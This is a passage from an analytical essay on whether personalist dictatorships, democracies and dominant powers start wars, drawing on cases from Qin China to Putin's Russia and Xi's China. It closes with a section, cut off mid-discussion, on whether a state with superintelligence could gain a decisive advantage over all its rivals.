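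The step from the model to the invasion is weaker. In the example above, wrong decisions rise from about 9 percent with the expert to 20 percent with the mediocre adviser, but all the additional errors are needless precautions. An invasion could be one of these if Putin attacked to prevent a danger that his advisers had exaggerated. Egorov and Sonin mainly make a broader point, that incompetent people also give bad advice on matters where treason is not an issue, which is plausible but not part of the mathematics. They write that theirs "is not a theory of war", and they illustrate it with historical cases and simulations but do not test it on conflict data.

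### NATO and the Russian empire

The political scientist John Mearsheimer blames the war in Ukraine on American efforts to enlarge NATO, an explanation that does not depend on Russia being a dictatorship. NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day become a member. William Burns, then the American ambassador in Moscow, had warned his government that Ukrainian membership was a red line for the whole Russian elite, not only Putin. After 2014, Western governments trained and armed Ukraine's forces. In December 2021 Russia demanded written guarantees against further enlargement, and the United States and NATO refused. On this view, a Russian politburo or an elected Russian president might also have used force, much as the United States might if a hostile alliance promised to admit Mexico.

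Putin did talk as if he felt threatened. When Burns, by then director of the CIA, telephoned him in November 2021, Putin complained that an American warship in the Black Sea had missiles that could reach him within minutes. But NATO enlargement explains Russia's hostility better than its decision to invade. Ukraine was nowhere near joining in 2022, and France and Germany had long resisted admitting it. Russia's annexation of four more Ukrainian provinces that September is also hard to explain as a defence against NATO.

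Imperial ideas explain the annexation better. In July 2021 Putin published a long essay arguing that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. Sonin (2024), in *Modern Imperialism and the Origins of the Russia-Ukraine War*, notes that such ideas had wide support. Even Russians who opposed the wars in Afghanistan and Chechnya mostly objected to their toll, seldom to expansion itself. But he concludes that imperialism was necessary but not sufficient for the war, since many countries stayed nostalgic for empire after losing their colonies and did not go to war to recover them. In his view, Russia did so because its institutions had decayed until nobody could stop Putin from acting on ideology, even when this badly hurt his own elite.

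Sonin's comparison is less clear than it looks, because voters do not always prevent an imperial war. France and the Netherlands both had elected governments when they fought to restore colonial rule in Asia after 1945. Their cases differ from Russia's, though, because they had ruled those colonies until the Second World War, whereas Ukraine had been independent for thirty years.

Oil is another possible cause. Days into the invasion, Weeks and Jeff Colgan pointed out in Good Authority that major oil exporters are about 50 percent more prone to conflict than other states. Oil revenue lets a ruler buy off opponents, build up an army and prepare for sanctions. Gomza (2022) adds in *Putin’s Inevitable Invasion* that personalist regimes tend to stagnate with age, which tempts their rulers to distract the public with a war. In a book introduced by Russia.Post's *‘Walking a Fine Line’* (2026),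 the sociologist Konstantin Gaaze traces the war to particular decisions, coalitions and disappointed expectations. He rejects explanations based on Russia's imperial mindset or Putin's character.

These causes can work together. A grievance over NATO or a belief in empire could give a Russian leader a motive to invade, and personal rule could remove the people who might have talked him out of it. The evidence about secrecy and untested assumptions supports the point about personal rule. It does not show that a Russian politburo would have refused to invade, and the Soviet one endorsed the invasion of Afghanistan.

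One case also cannot show how much personal rule raises the risk of war. Scholars study Putin's Russia because it invaded Ukraine, but the personalist rulers of Belarus and Turkmenistan started no war of their own in 2022. Putin had already used force in Georgia in 2008, Crimea in 2014 and Syria in 2015. Those operations had few serious consequences for him, so a leader with honest advisers might also have expected the next one to go well.

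Later events fit the theory more closely. By early 2026 the war had killed an estimated 400,000 Russian soldiers and gained Russia another 13 percent of Ukraine's territory. Putin remained in office, as CNAS (2022) had thought most likely in the war's first week. A Carnegie Endowment researcher (2026) describes a Russian elite that can no longer act independently in politics and merely carries out the tasks it receives. If Putin cares most about holding power, the invasion may not have been a mistake from his point of view, a possibility VoxEU raised early in the war.

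### China under Xi Jinping

Weeks classed China after Mao's death as a machine and expected such regimes to be cautious. In 2022 she and Colgan still gave the decades between Mao and Xi as an example of collective rule. By then, collective rule no longer described China well. Xi became party leader in 2012 and abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018. In 2022 he took a third term as party leader and filled the party's top committee with allies.

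Xi then moved against the army's leaders. The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, had seven members after the 2022 party congress, including Xi as chairman. By the end of January 2026 he had removed or placed under investigation five of the other six. The last two were Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff, and Zhang Youxia, the most senior general and one of the few with combat experience. The army's newspaper accused both men of undermining the chairman's authority.

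For China, the answers to several questions in Weeks's index, including whether high office depends on the leader's favour, would now point towards personal rule. In 2025 Madison Schramm, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, still described China as a party system, though one that Xi's consolidation of power might tip towards personal rule. The purges are ambiguous, because a leader who must keep removing his own appointees may be very powerful or may not trust his hold on the army.

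Egorov argued in 2023 that China had avoided Russia's decline by changing its leader about once a decade, which reset the process before repression got out of hand. He saw no reason why Xi's second decade would not lead China toward the same decline, though slowly. In his model, a ruler who dismisses an experienced general appears to be trading competence for loyalty.

Susan Shirk, a scholar of Chinese politics, is more critical of collective rule. In *Overreach* (2022), she traces China's more aggressive foreign policy to the years before Xi, when a weak collective leadership let the navy, the security services and other agencies pursue their own projects. This resembles the logrolling Jack Snyder described in imperial Germany. Shirk thinks Xi's concentration of power then made the problem worse, because officials competed to please him.

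None of the statistical studies estimates the risk of a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. Kim's finding that a boss had about twice a machine's odds of starting a dispute suggests roughly how much a change of regime might matter. If a machine's collective leadership had, for example, a 1 percent chance of attacking Taiwan in any year, a boss would have about a 2 percent chance. Over ten years, the risk would be about 10 percent under a machine and 18 percent under a boss. But Kim's disputes were mostly threats and skirmishes, and nobody knows whether the same ratio applies to an invasion across more than 100 kilometres of sea.

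China's record does not yet show that Xi is more dangerous than his predecessors. Large military exercises around Taiwan became frequent after August 2022, but China also fired missiles into the waters off the island in 1995 and 1996, under collective rule. Its last war, against Vietnam in 1979, also came before Xi. The deadliest known clash of Xi's first thirteen years in power was a border fight with India in 2020 that killed 20 Indian soldiers and at least four Chinese.

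The purges could make war either less or more likely. An army that has lost its most experienced commanders is less ready for a difficult landing, which gives Xi a reason to wait. But the new officers have seen what happened to their predecessors and may not dare to tell him that the army is unready. Xi could then start a war in the mistaken belief that his army was ready, as Putin did in 2022.

### Who started the wars

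Mukhametov's *The Initiation of Interstate Armed Conflicts and Military Rule* (2026) compares regimes by listing the 38 wars between states that began from 1946 to 2007 and recording who started each one. Unlike most studies of disputes, it excludes threats and skirmishes. The table uses Geddes, Wright and Frantz's classification and shows numbers of wars, converted from Mukhametov's percentages.

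| Regime that started the war | Share | Number of wars |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 32% | 12 |
| Party regime | 29% | 11 |
| Personalist regime | 18% | 7 |
| Military regime | 16% | 6 |
| Monarchy | 5% | 2 |

Mukhametov concludes that military governments are not the most warlike dictatorships and that personalist ones are typically more warlike. His figures support the first claim, although party regimes started more wars than either. Personalist regimes started only one more war than military regimes, and that difference could come from the Korean War, since the classification counts North Korea as personalist in 1950, before Kim Il Sung had removed his rivals.

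More seriously, Mukhametov does not adjust for how common each type of regime was. If party regimes governed for twice as many country-years as personalist ones, their 11 wars would be spread over twice the time, and personalist regimes would have the higher rate. His finding that military dictators start more wars than juntas has the same weakness. He found only one war started by a junta, the Falklands War, but juntas are also rare and usually short-lived. His most useful result is that every war he attributes to military rulers involved a territorial dispute, which agrees with Kim's explanation of their aggression.

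His list ends fifteen years before the invasion of Ukraine. The next table gives the best-known attacks and border conflicts between states from February 2022 to February 2026. "First" means the first to use large-scale force.

| Began | Who moved first | Against | Regime that moved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia | Ukraine | Personalist |
| 2022 | Rwanda, in support of rebels | DR Congo | Party regime with a dominant leader |
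| September 2022 | Azerbaijan | Armenia | Personalist |
| September 2022 | Disputed | Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan | Unclear |
| January 2024 | Iran | Pakistan | Clerical |
| April 2024 | Israel, by bombing an Iranian consulate in Syria | Iran | Democracy |
| May 2025 | India | Pakistan | Democracy |
| June 2025 | Israel | Iran | Democracy |
| July 2025 | Disputed | Thailand and Cambodia | Unclear |
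| October 2025 | Pakistan, by the Taliban's account | Afghanistan | Elected government with a powerful army |
| January 2026 | United States | Venezuela | Democracy |
| February 2026 | United States and Israel | Iran | Democracies |

Democracies moved first in five of the ten cases with a likely initiator, or four without India, which some datasets no longer count as a democracy. Personalist regimes moved first in two, or three if Rwanda counts as personalist. But Russia's invasion killed far more soldiers than any of the others.

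These figures do not overturn the research on dictatorships, which compares rates over thousands of country-years. Only three democracies carried out all five attacks, and most democracies attacked nobody. Who counts as the attacker also depends on the coding. India struck Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-held Kashmir, a massacre it blamed on Pakistan. Iran had supplied weapons to groups that were fighting Israel. None of the five attacks was against another democracy, so they are consistent with peace between democracies, but they do not support the broader claim that democracies are peaceful towards everyone.

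### Why democracies attack

Schramm's book *Why Democracies Fight Dictators* (2025) argues that liberal democracies are especially likely to attack personalist regimes. It begins with a statistical analysis and then studies the Suez crisis of 1956 and the long American conflict with Saddam Hussein, according to Macdonald's *A new book asks* (2025). People tend to blame individuals more readily than groups, and a personalist regime has a single leader to blame. Since the Second World War, democratic leaders have also tended to see such rulers as new Hitlers. This makes them angry, and anger makes people more willing to take risks, whereas fear makes them more careful.

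If Schramm is right, personalist regimes are in more conflicts partly because of how democracies see them. That would not explain why personalist regimes moved first more often than democracies did in Reiter and Stam's data.

Her two cases could have other explanations. Gamal Abdel Nasser had seized the Suez Canal and Saddam had conquered Kuwait, so democratic leaders had reasons to act besides hatred of the two men. American leaders also fixated on Nasser in 1956, yet the United States opposed the attack by Britain and France and forced them to withdraw.

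Another explanation concerns the democracy's leader. The political scientist Brandon Bolte and four colleagues studied right-wing populist leaders from 1886 to 2014. These leaders describe their nation as the victim of foreigners and global institutions and promise to restore its status, by force if necessary. The researchers found that such leaders started more disputes than others only in democracies where citizens' groups were active in politics. Populist dictators did not reliably act on their threats.

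Bolte and his colleagues attribute the difference to a form of audience cost, in which an elected populist's rhetoric rouses citizens' groups that then press him to act on it. In survey experiments in India and Japan, this kind of rhetoric raised confidence in a leader among voters of all parties. The result agrees with Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's findings on audience costs.

However, the experiments test only part of the explanation. They show that voters like the rhetoric, but not that citizens' groups then push a leader into a dispute. Bolte also uses Narendra Modi and Donald Trump as examples, but the data end in 2014, the year Modi took office in India and before Trump took office in the United States.

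## States that no rival could hold back

Almost every ruler in these studies had to consider which other states might retaliate. Putin invaded Ukraine but not Poland, which NATO's members had promised to defend, and anyone planning an attack on Taiwan has to consider the American navy. The studies therefore compare regimes that were nearly always restrained by other states. A few states in history were so much stronger than their neighbours that they faced little such restraint. They are too few and too different for statistics, but their records show how aggressively various kinds of government acted when other states could do little to stop them.

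### Why states fail to unite against the strongest

States can balance against a stronger one by building up their own armies and copying its methods, or by forming an alliance. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz believed that dominance had led to balancing "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". In *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007), Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth doubt this and give several reasons why balancing fails.

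One reason rivals may fail to stop a rising power is that each can lose more by joining an alliance than it gains from its own contribution. Suppose six states face a rising power, and stopping it would be worth 10 to each of them. Each state that joins an alliance loses 4 and raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points. That increase is worth only 1.5 to the state on average, so it stays out and hopes the others will stop the rising power. If all six joined, the chance of success would be 90 percent, and each would gain 9 on average and lose 4.

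Governments also misjudge which state is the greatest threat. Several may look dangerous at once, and a weaker neighbour can seem more alarming than a stronger but distant power. The rising state can encourage such mistakes, or offer a share of the spoils to states that stay neutral or change sides.

Balancing can also come too late. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth argue that once a state's lead passes a certain point, more strength makes opposition less likely, because rivals would have to give up too much to match it. If the leader in the example grew so strong that each ally added only 5 percentage points to the chance of success, all six together would have a 30 percent chance. That would be worth 3 to each ally, but each would still give up 4 by joining, so even a perfectly united alliance would no longer be worth joining.

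The historian Bret Devereaux describes this reversal in *Collections* (2023), using Rome's wars in Italy. Most other Italian states had reason to oppose Rome while they could still contain it. Once they had failed, they had reason to support it, in the hope of keeping some independence as clients. Their interests can reverse again if the leading state suffers a setback, so an empire of vassals may decline slowly and then collapse suddenly.

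### Eight state systems

Scholars developed the theory of balancing mainly from modern European history. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examined eight cases from other regions or earlier times, including the Assyrian empire, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia up to 1900. They found that one state repeatedly came to dominate the others.

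They found that domination was likely when the rising state could govern the territory it conquered, so that each conquest added to its strength, and no new great power could arrive from outside the region. Assyria dominated the Middle East until 612 BC, when the Babylonians destroyed its capital with the help of such an outsider, the Medes, a people from the Iranian highlands who had only recently become a major power.

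Wohlforth and his colleagues argue that their choice of cases does not matter, since a single counterexample refutes a universal law. That is a good answer to Waltz, but it does not show how often balancing works. After reviewing four books on the subject, the political scientist Daniel Nexon similarly concluded in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) that the strong versions of the theory do not fit the evidence, though a weaker version might.

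### Qin, which conquered everyone

Seven large kingdoms competed for power in China in the fourth century BC. Qin, the westernmost, had been one of the weaker ones. Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) traces its rise to reforms that began in 356 BC. Qin gave land to registered men, taxed most of what they produced above subsistence, and conscripted them into the army. It also replaced nobles with officials whom the court chose for ability.

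| | 656–357 BC | 356–221 BC |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 161 | 95 |
| Wars that Qin started | 11 (7%) | 51 (54%) |
| Average time between wars that Qin started | 27 years | 2.7 years |

Qin won 47 of the 51 wars it started in the later period, and faced an alliance in only eight of them. It defeated or broke up five of those alliances, and the other three beat it without doing lasting damage. Its six rivals were often busy attacking each other, and those attacks made up 27 of the 95 wars.

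Bribery and deceit also contributed much to Qin's success. In 312 BC, Qin promised the king of Chu 600 *li* of land if he abandoned his alliance with Qi. He did, but Qin gave him only six. Chu attacked in anger, lost badly and had to give up 600 *li* of its own. Half a century later, after failing to beat Zhao's army in two years of fighting, Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the army's commander dismissed, then won a crushing victory over his successor. Qin also killed great numbers of captured and defeated soldiers so that its rivals could not rebuild their armies.

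By 257 BC Qin held about half the combined territory of the seven states. Hui thinks the other six could no longer match it even together, yet ten years later an alliance under a single general drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials to spread a rumour that the general wanted his king's throne, and the king dismissed him. It is therefore hard to tell, even in hindsight, when resistance becomes hopeless.

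Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC. Its king, Zheng, took the title of First Emperor and went on expanding beyond the old frontiers. No foreign state could stop him, but his campaigns required heavy taxes, forced labour and military service from his subjects. After he died, revolts spread across the empire, and the dynasty fell in 206 BC. The Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire using much of Qin's administration, so the conquered states did not regain lasting independence.

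Qin was a hereditary monarchy with no council of nobles strong enough to check the king, which makes it closer to a boss than to a machine. But its rivals were monarchies too, and they also attacked their neighbours when they could. The conquests took several kings more than a century, so one man's character can't explain them either. Qin's greater strength better explains why it attacked so much more often after 356 BC. However, the reforms that strengthened Qin also removed the nobles from government, so its power and its regime changed at the same time.

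### Elected governments with colonies

Hui argues that European rulers seldom treated one another as brutally as Qin treated its rivals. They relied on hired soldiers, loans and allies, so they were in no position to wipe out a defeated state, and they usually kept to diplomatic norms. But they used the same kind of brutality as Qin against the peoples they colonised.

Britain and France carried out the largest of these conquests in the nineteenth century. Britain had an elected parliament throughout, and after 1884 most of its men could vote. France allows a rough comparison within one country because its form of government changed several times. Giving men the vote did not stop France from conquering weaker peoples. King Charles X invaded Algeria in 1830, and every later regime carried on the conquest. The Third Republic, whose parliament French men elected, added Tunisia, northern Vietnam,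 Madagascar and much of West Africa.

Kant expected citizens to refuse wars in which they would lose their lives and property, but in many of these wars they lost little. In one morning at Omdurman in Sudan, in 1898, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 men, who had no vote in British elections, and lost about 50 of its own.

French politics in 1885 shows how weak the restraint could be. News of a retreat in northern Vietnam reached Paris in March, and within days parliament brought down the prime minister, Jules Ferry, punishing him for the setback as the theory of accountable government predicts. But in December the deputies voted 274 to 270 to pay for staying, and France held Vietnam for almost seventy more years.

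Officials far from the capital started some of the wars. In 1879 Bartle Frere, Britain's high commissioner in southern Africa, provoked a war with the Zulu kingdom although his government had told him to avoid one. Britain won and annexed the kingdom in 1887. A cabinet that had not wanted war could still keep what its officials had taken, much as Japan's government did with Manchuria in 1931.

Rival empires limited Britain and France more than voters did. In 1896 the two agreed to leave the centre of Siam (now Thailand) independent, as a buffer between their colonies. Two years later a French expedition gave up a fort on the upper Nile rather than fight the British army that had won at Omdurman. Strong local resistance also occasionally stopped an empire from expanding, as when Ethiopia kept its independence by defeating an invading Italian army in 1896.

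The usual data on conflict between states leave out most of these conquests. For years before 1920, the Correlates of War Project counts a country as a state only if it had at least half a million people and both Britain and France, the two largest colonial powers, kept diplomatic missions there. Their diplomatic decisions therefore helped determine whether the countries they conquered count as states.

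The United States has a similar record. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal points out in *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) that President Woodrow Wilson could easily defend the territorial integrity of other countries after the First World War, because the United States had already finished taking land from Native Americans. Democracies' good record in the interstate data therefore covers how they treat states with armies and embassies, not how they treat people too weak to resist.

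### The Soviet Union in Eastern Europe

In 1944 and 1945 the Red Army drove the Germans out of Eastern Europe and stayed. Stalin, a boss, annexed the Baltic states, eastern Poland and parts of several other countries. By 1949 he had also helped communists take control of governments from East Germany to Bulgaria. These countries remained formally independent, but Moscow decided how far their policies could differ from its own.

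Stalin did not take everything within reach. Finland had fought on Germany's side, yet it kept its elected government in return for signing a treaty to help resist any German attack through its territory. Soviet troops left northern Norway in 1945 and the Danish island of Bornholm in 1946. They also left northern Iran that year, after American and British protests. When Yugoslavia's communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, broke with Moscow in 1948, Stalin blockaded his country and plotted to kill him but did not invade. Finland and Yugoslavia would both have fought back, and by 1948 Stalin also had to consider what the United States might do.

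The machine that governed after Stalin's death annexed nothing more in Europe, and in 1955 it withdrew its troops from Austria. But it sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 to keep control of what Stalin had taken. The United States and its allies had founded NATO in 1949, so any further advance in Europe would have risked a nuclear war. That risk, rather than collective leadership, probably explains some of the machine's greater caution.

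Soviet control of Eastern Europe ended in 1989 without a foreign attack. Mikhail Gorbachev and his colleagues decided not to use force when people there turned against their communist governments. Holding the region had become expensive and the Soviet economy was in trouble, but the army could still have tried to hold it.

### Four years with the only bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. In between, an elected government had a weapon that no rival had. It used two bombs to end the war with Japan and none afterwards. It kept control of some Pacific islands under a United Nations trusteeship. In 1946 it gave the Philippines independence and proposed putting all atomic energy under international control. The Soviet government rejected the plan, which would have required it to accept inspections before the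 Americans gave up their bombs.

Some Americans wanted to use the country's nuclear monopoly to stop rivals from building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project to build the American one, argued in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. President Harry Truman did not try this, nor did he use the bomb to stop communists from seizing power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that summer, Truman supplied the city by air.

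The American monopoly on nuclear weapons was a much smaller advantage than the word "monopoly" suggests, so democracy may not explain this restraint. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. They concluded that it would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop the Red Army from advancing into Western Europe. Truman would also have been starting another world war soon after the American public had demanded that its soldiers be brought home from the last one.

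Stalin successfully countered the American nuclear monopoly with a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb and spies inside the American project. The monopoly lasted only four years, partly because the United States had no safe way to stop a rival from catching up.

### American primacy after 1991

When the Soviet Union broke up, the United States had no equal. By Brooks and Wohlforth's figures, the American share of all major powers' defence spending rose from 47 percent in 1991 to 66 percent in 2006, although balancing theory predicted that other great powers would arm or ally against the United States. The country was spending about 4 percent of its national income on defence, compared with an average of 7.5 percent during the Cold War, so it could have spent far more to answer a challenger.

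Brooks and Wohlforth take this as evidence that balancing had become too expensive. But the other powers may not have been afraid, since most of the strongest were American allies and nobody expected the United States to conquer them. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that states have often balanced when their survival was not at stake, and that China or Russia would probably have done so if they had been rich enough. Both explanations may be right, for different countries. Germany and Japan had little reason to want a counterweight, while China had a reason but lacked the means.

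Nuno Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), argues that a world with one great power is prone to conflict, though not between great powers. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with the United States could turn to the Soviet Union for protection. Afterwards it had to give in or defend itself, for instance by seeking nuclear weapons, and the United States might attack to stop it. In an earlier article, Monteiro calculated that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the Cold War ended. Those 22 years made up less than a tenth of American history but included more than a quarter of the country's time at war.

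His measure counts years of war, whatever the size of the war. The Korean and Vietnam wars each killed far more Americans than all the wars of those 22 years together, and the longest of the later wars, in Afghanistan, followed an attack on American soil. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that a democracy with no equal in power will stay out of wars.

The United States overthrew the governments of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. *The Return of Conquest?* notes that the United States annexed neither country and left their borders unchanged. Neither army could resist the invasion for long, but insurgents inflicted enough losses to turn American voters against the occupations. The United States withdrew most of its troops from Iraq in 2011 and the last from Afghanistan in 2021. It never attacked Russia or China, whose nuclear weapons could have destroyed American cities.

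Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2023 that the United States was still the only superpower. *The End of the American Era*, a reply to them, agrees that the country was the strongest state but argues that its lead was no longer large enough for the world to count as unipolar.

None of these five cases involved a decisive strategic advantage over the whole world, meaning the ability to overcome all rivals together. Britain and France had to worry about each other. The Soviet Union faced the United States, which faced the Red Army before 1949 and Russian missiles after 1991. Qin had no equal left in the world it knew, but it still depended on millions of peasants who grew its food, paid its taxes and filled its army, and who could revolt. The later powers all needed soldiers and taxpayers too, so their own people could limit them even where foreigners could not.

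### Smaller conquests since 1945

The American decision not to annex Iraq was typical of its time. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, collected new data on attempts to take territory by force and found that attempts on whole states became rare, but that attempts on parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had thought. Those researchers had concluded that attempts of both kinds nearly stopped after 1975, because governments had come to accept that borders should not change by conquest.

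The way governments take land has also changed. Before 1945, a government that wanted land often started a war and then tried to occupy as much as it could. In Foreign Affairs, Altman describes a newer strategy of seizing a small area quickly, with little bloodshed, and then trying to avoid a war. Russia did this in Crimea in 2014. Argentina's junta tried it in the Falklands, but the seizure led to war.

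Many of the areas that states have seized since 1945 have little economic value and few inhabitants. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, propose that those who seize them often want to be seen doing it, and that officers' career ambitions are frequently the motive. If so, some conquest attempts begin with commanders who hope for promotion, below the level that most theories of regime type address. A party leadership with firm control of its army might prevent such attempts, while even an elected civilian government might not if its army were unruly.

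Some invaders still try to take whole states. Saddam annexed Kuwait in 1990, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine an outlier because it aimed at an entire country. Personalist rulers ordered both invasions, but two cases are weak evidence of a pattern. The article warns that other powers may be tempted to do the same if Russia keeps the land it has taken, especially if other governments recognise the transfer.

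Altman's findings are consistent with governments still wanting territory. A state that takes a small area and then stops usually expects that the victim and its allies will not go to war over the loss. If it had no war to fear, it would lose that reason to stop. It might still stop because it believed conquest was wrong, but the two motives are hard to tell apart while conquest remains both dangerous and disreputable.

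### States that could build a bomb

A state has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so. Other states may hesitate to attack it, because it might finish a bomb during a long war or decide to build one afterwards. *When personalism matters* (2024) uses statistical evidence to test whether governments become more aggressive when latency gives them less reason to fear retaliation, and whether this depends on the type of regime.

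The study covers directed dyad-years from 1945 to 2000. It counts a state as latent if it did not yet have a bomb but had at least a laboratory-scale plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. It takes the personalism index from Weeks and controls for military power, rivalries, alliances, distance, trade and existing nuclear weapons.

In an otherwise average pair of states, the yearly chance that the first state would start a dispute with the second was about 0.00015 if the first state was not latent and 0.00021 if it was, an increase of 40 percent. A state with 149 possible targets would therefore start an average of one dispute every 45 years without latency and one every 32 years with it. Other states were also less likely to start disputes with latent states, so latency seems to have protected them.

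The increase in aggression came mainly from personalist regimes. The effect of latency grew with the leader's personal power and was statistically significant only where the personalism index was above about 0.66, meaning that roughly six or more of its eight questions had answers pointing to one-man rule. The interaction between latency and personal power remained significant when the study added a baseline for each pair of states. Personalist regimes were also more likely to seek the capacity, with a predicted chance of 9.9 percent, against 5.3 percent for other regimes.

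This fits Weeks's theory, because a personalist ruler with less to fear from foreigners has nobody at home to hold him back. An earlier search for a similar pattern in leaders' characters found no sign that latency made hawkish leaders start more disputes than other leaders, which suggests that institutions matter more here than personality.

The result is not very secure, however. The threshold of 0.66 holds only at the looser 10 percent level of significance, and in one of the study's additional checks the interaction narrowly missed even that level. Most regimes score close to 0 or 1, so there is little information about those in between. A ruler who expects to fight his neighbours also has a reason to build enrichment plants, and then the plan for conflict would come before the latency. The plants can attract attacks as well as deter them. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and Iranian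 nuclear sites in 2025.

Nuclear latency also falls far short of military superiority. A laboratory and some uranium would not have enabled Iraq to defeat the United States in 1990, and Saddam lost Kuwait within seven months of invading it. The study measures how rulers behave when retaliation becomes somewhat less likely but many other states can still defeat them.

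## Whether superintelligence would end the balance of power, 2014 to 2026

No dominant state of the past could have overcome all its rivals together, but some AI researchers and strategists think a state with superintelligence could. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science, engineering and strategy. Nobody had built it by late 2026, so the argument relies on forecasts, analogies and knowledge of existing weapons.

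The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it dominate the world. If it then becomes the single authority that can settle every major global question, Bostrom calls it a singleton. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may require far more than the power to destroy. A state that could burn every city on Earth would not have a decisive strategic advantage if other states could burn its cities in return.

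### From faster research to domination

The argument is that AI that can do AI research would help its owner build better AI, which would do the research faster still, so a small lead over rivals would become a large one. The owner would use that lead to design new weapons, break into its rivals' computers and run automated factories, until the rivals could no longer resist, even together.

Bostrom writes that leading technology projects of the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, as KatjaGrace (2014) summarises in *Superintelligence 7*. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on how long AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes ten years, a rival six months behind stays close throughout, but if it takes a week, the leader finishes before the rival has begun.

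*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the research loop an "intelligence recursion". Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has described it as thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and expects it to take months.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument to war in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when, by his estimate, the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a few months might be enough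 if AI improved very quickly.

Aschenbrenner's main fear is that an authoritarian state, above all China, would use such a lead to conquer the world. He admits he does not know what China's leaders intend, and bases his fear mostly on how they have treated people under their rule and on their threats against Taiwan. His military argument would apply equally to a democracy, and he wants the United States and its allies to keep the lead and use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else.

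Other states could still balance against the leading state unless its lead was large enough, lasted long enough to use, stayed hidden until it was too late to respond, and protected it from nuclear retaliation.

### How large a lead a few months would give

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead when AI takes over its research, and progress then runs at ten times the earlier pace. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made seven and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too, so it falls no further behind, but it doesn't catch up unless it copies the leader or the leader hits a limit.

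| Gap between leader and rival | Lead at ten times the earlier pace | Pace needed for a 20-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.3 years | 60 times |
| 9 months | 7.5 years | 27 times |
| 2 years | 20 years | 10 times |

Aschenbrenner's estimate of a century of technological progress in under a decade is a little more than ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a two-year lead would equal a little over twenty years of normal progress, similar to the lead in the Gulf War, so his figures are consistent. But the measured gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 was less than two years.

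The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so this is a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions.

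Other estimates measure the gap in performance rather than time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall of Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent, though the Chinese state owns that newspaper. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. He attributes this risk to American export controls on chips, China's immature chip industry and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one.

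If the leader's progress became ten times faster, a gap of four to ten months would become a lead of roughly three to eight years. That is a serious advantage, but the American atomic monopoly lasted four years and did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. To turn the same gap into a 20-year lead, the leader would need progress 24 to 60 times faster than before, in weapons as well as software.

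Nobody knows whether research will speed up that much. By late 2026, AI was already doing a growing share of the research at the leading companies. Epoch AI's figures imply that the best closed models improved about as much every four months as GPT-5.5 did on GPT-5. But these figures measure how fast AI products improved, and the pace might change suddenly at a laboratory that automated its research. The tests also cover only models that outsiders can use. If one country's laboratories keep much stronger models to themselves, the real gap is larger than the measured one.

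#### Rivals that advance together

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in a note for KatjaGrace's summary that new technologies usually spread before one group can use them to defeat everyone else. He calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

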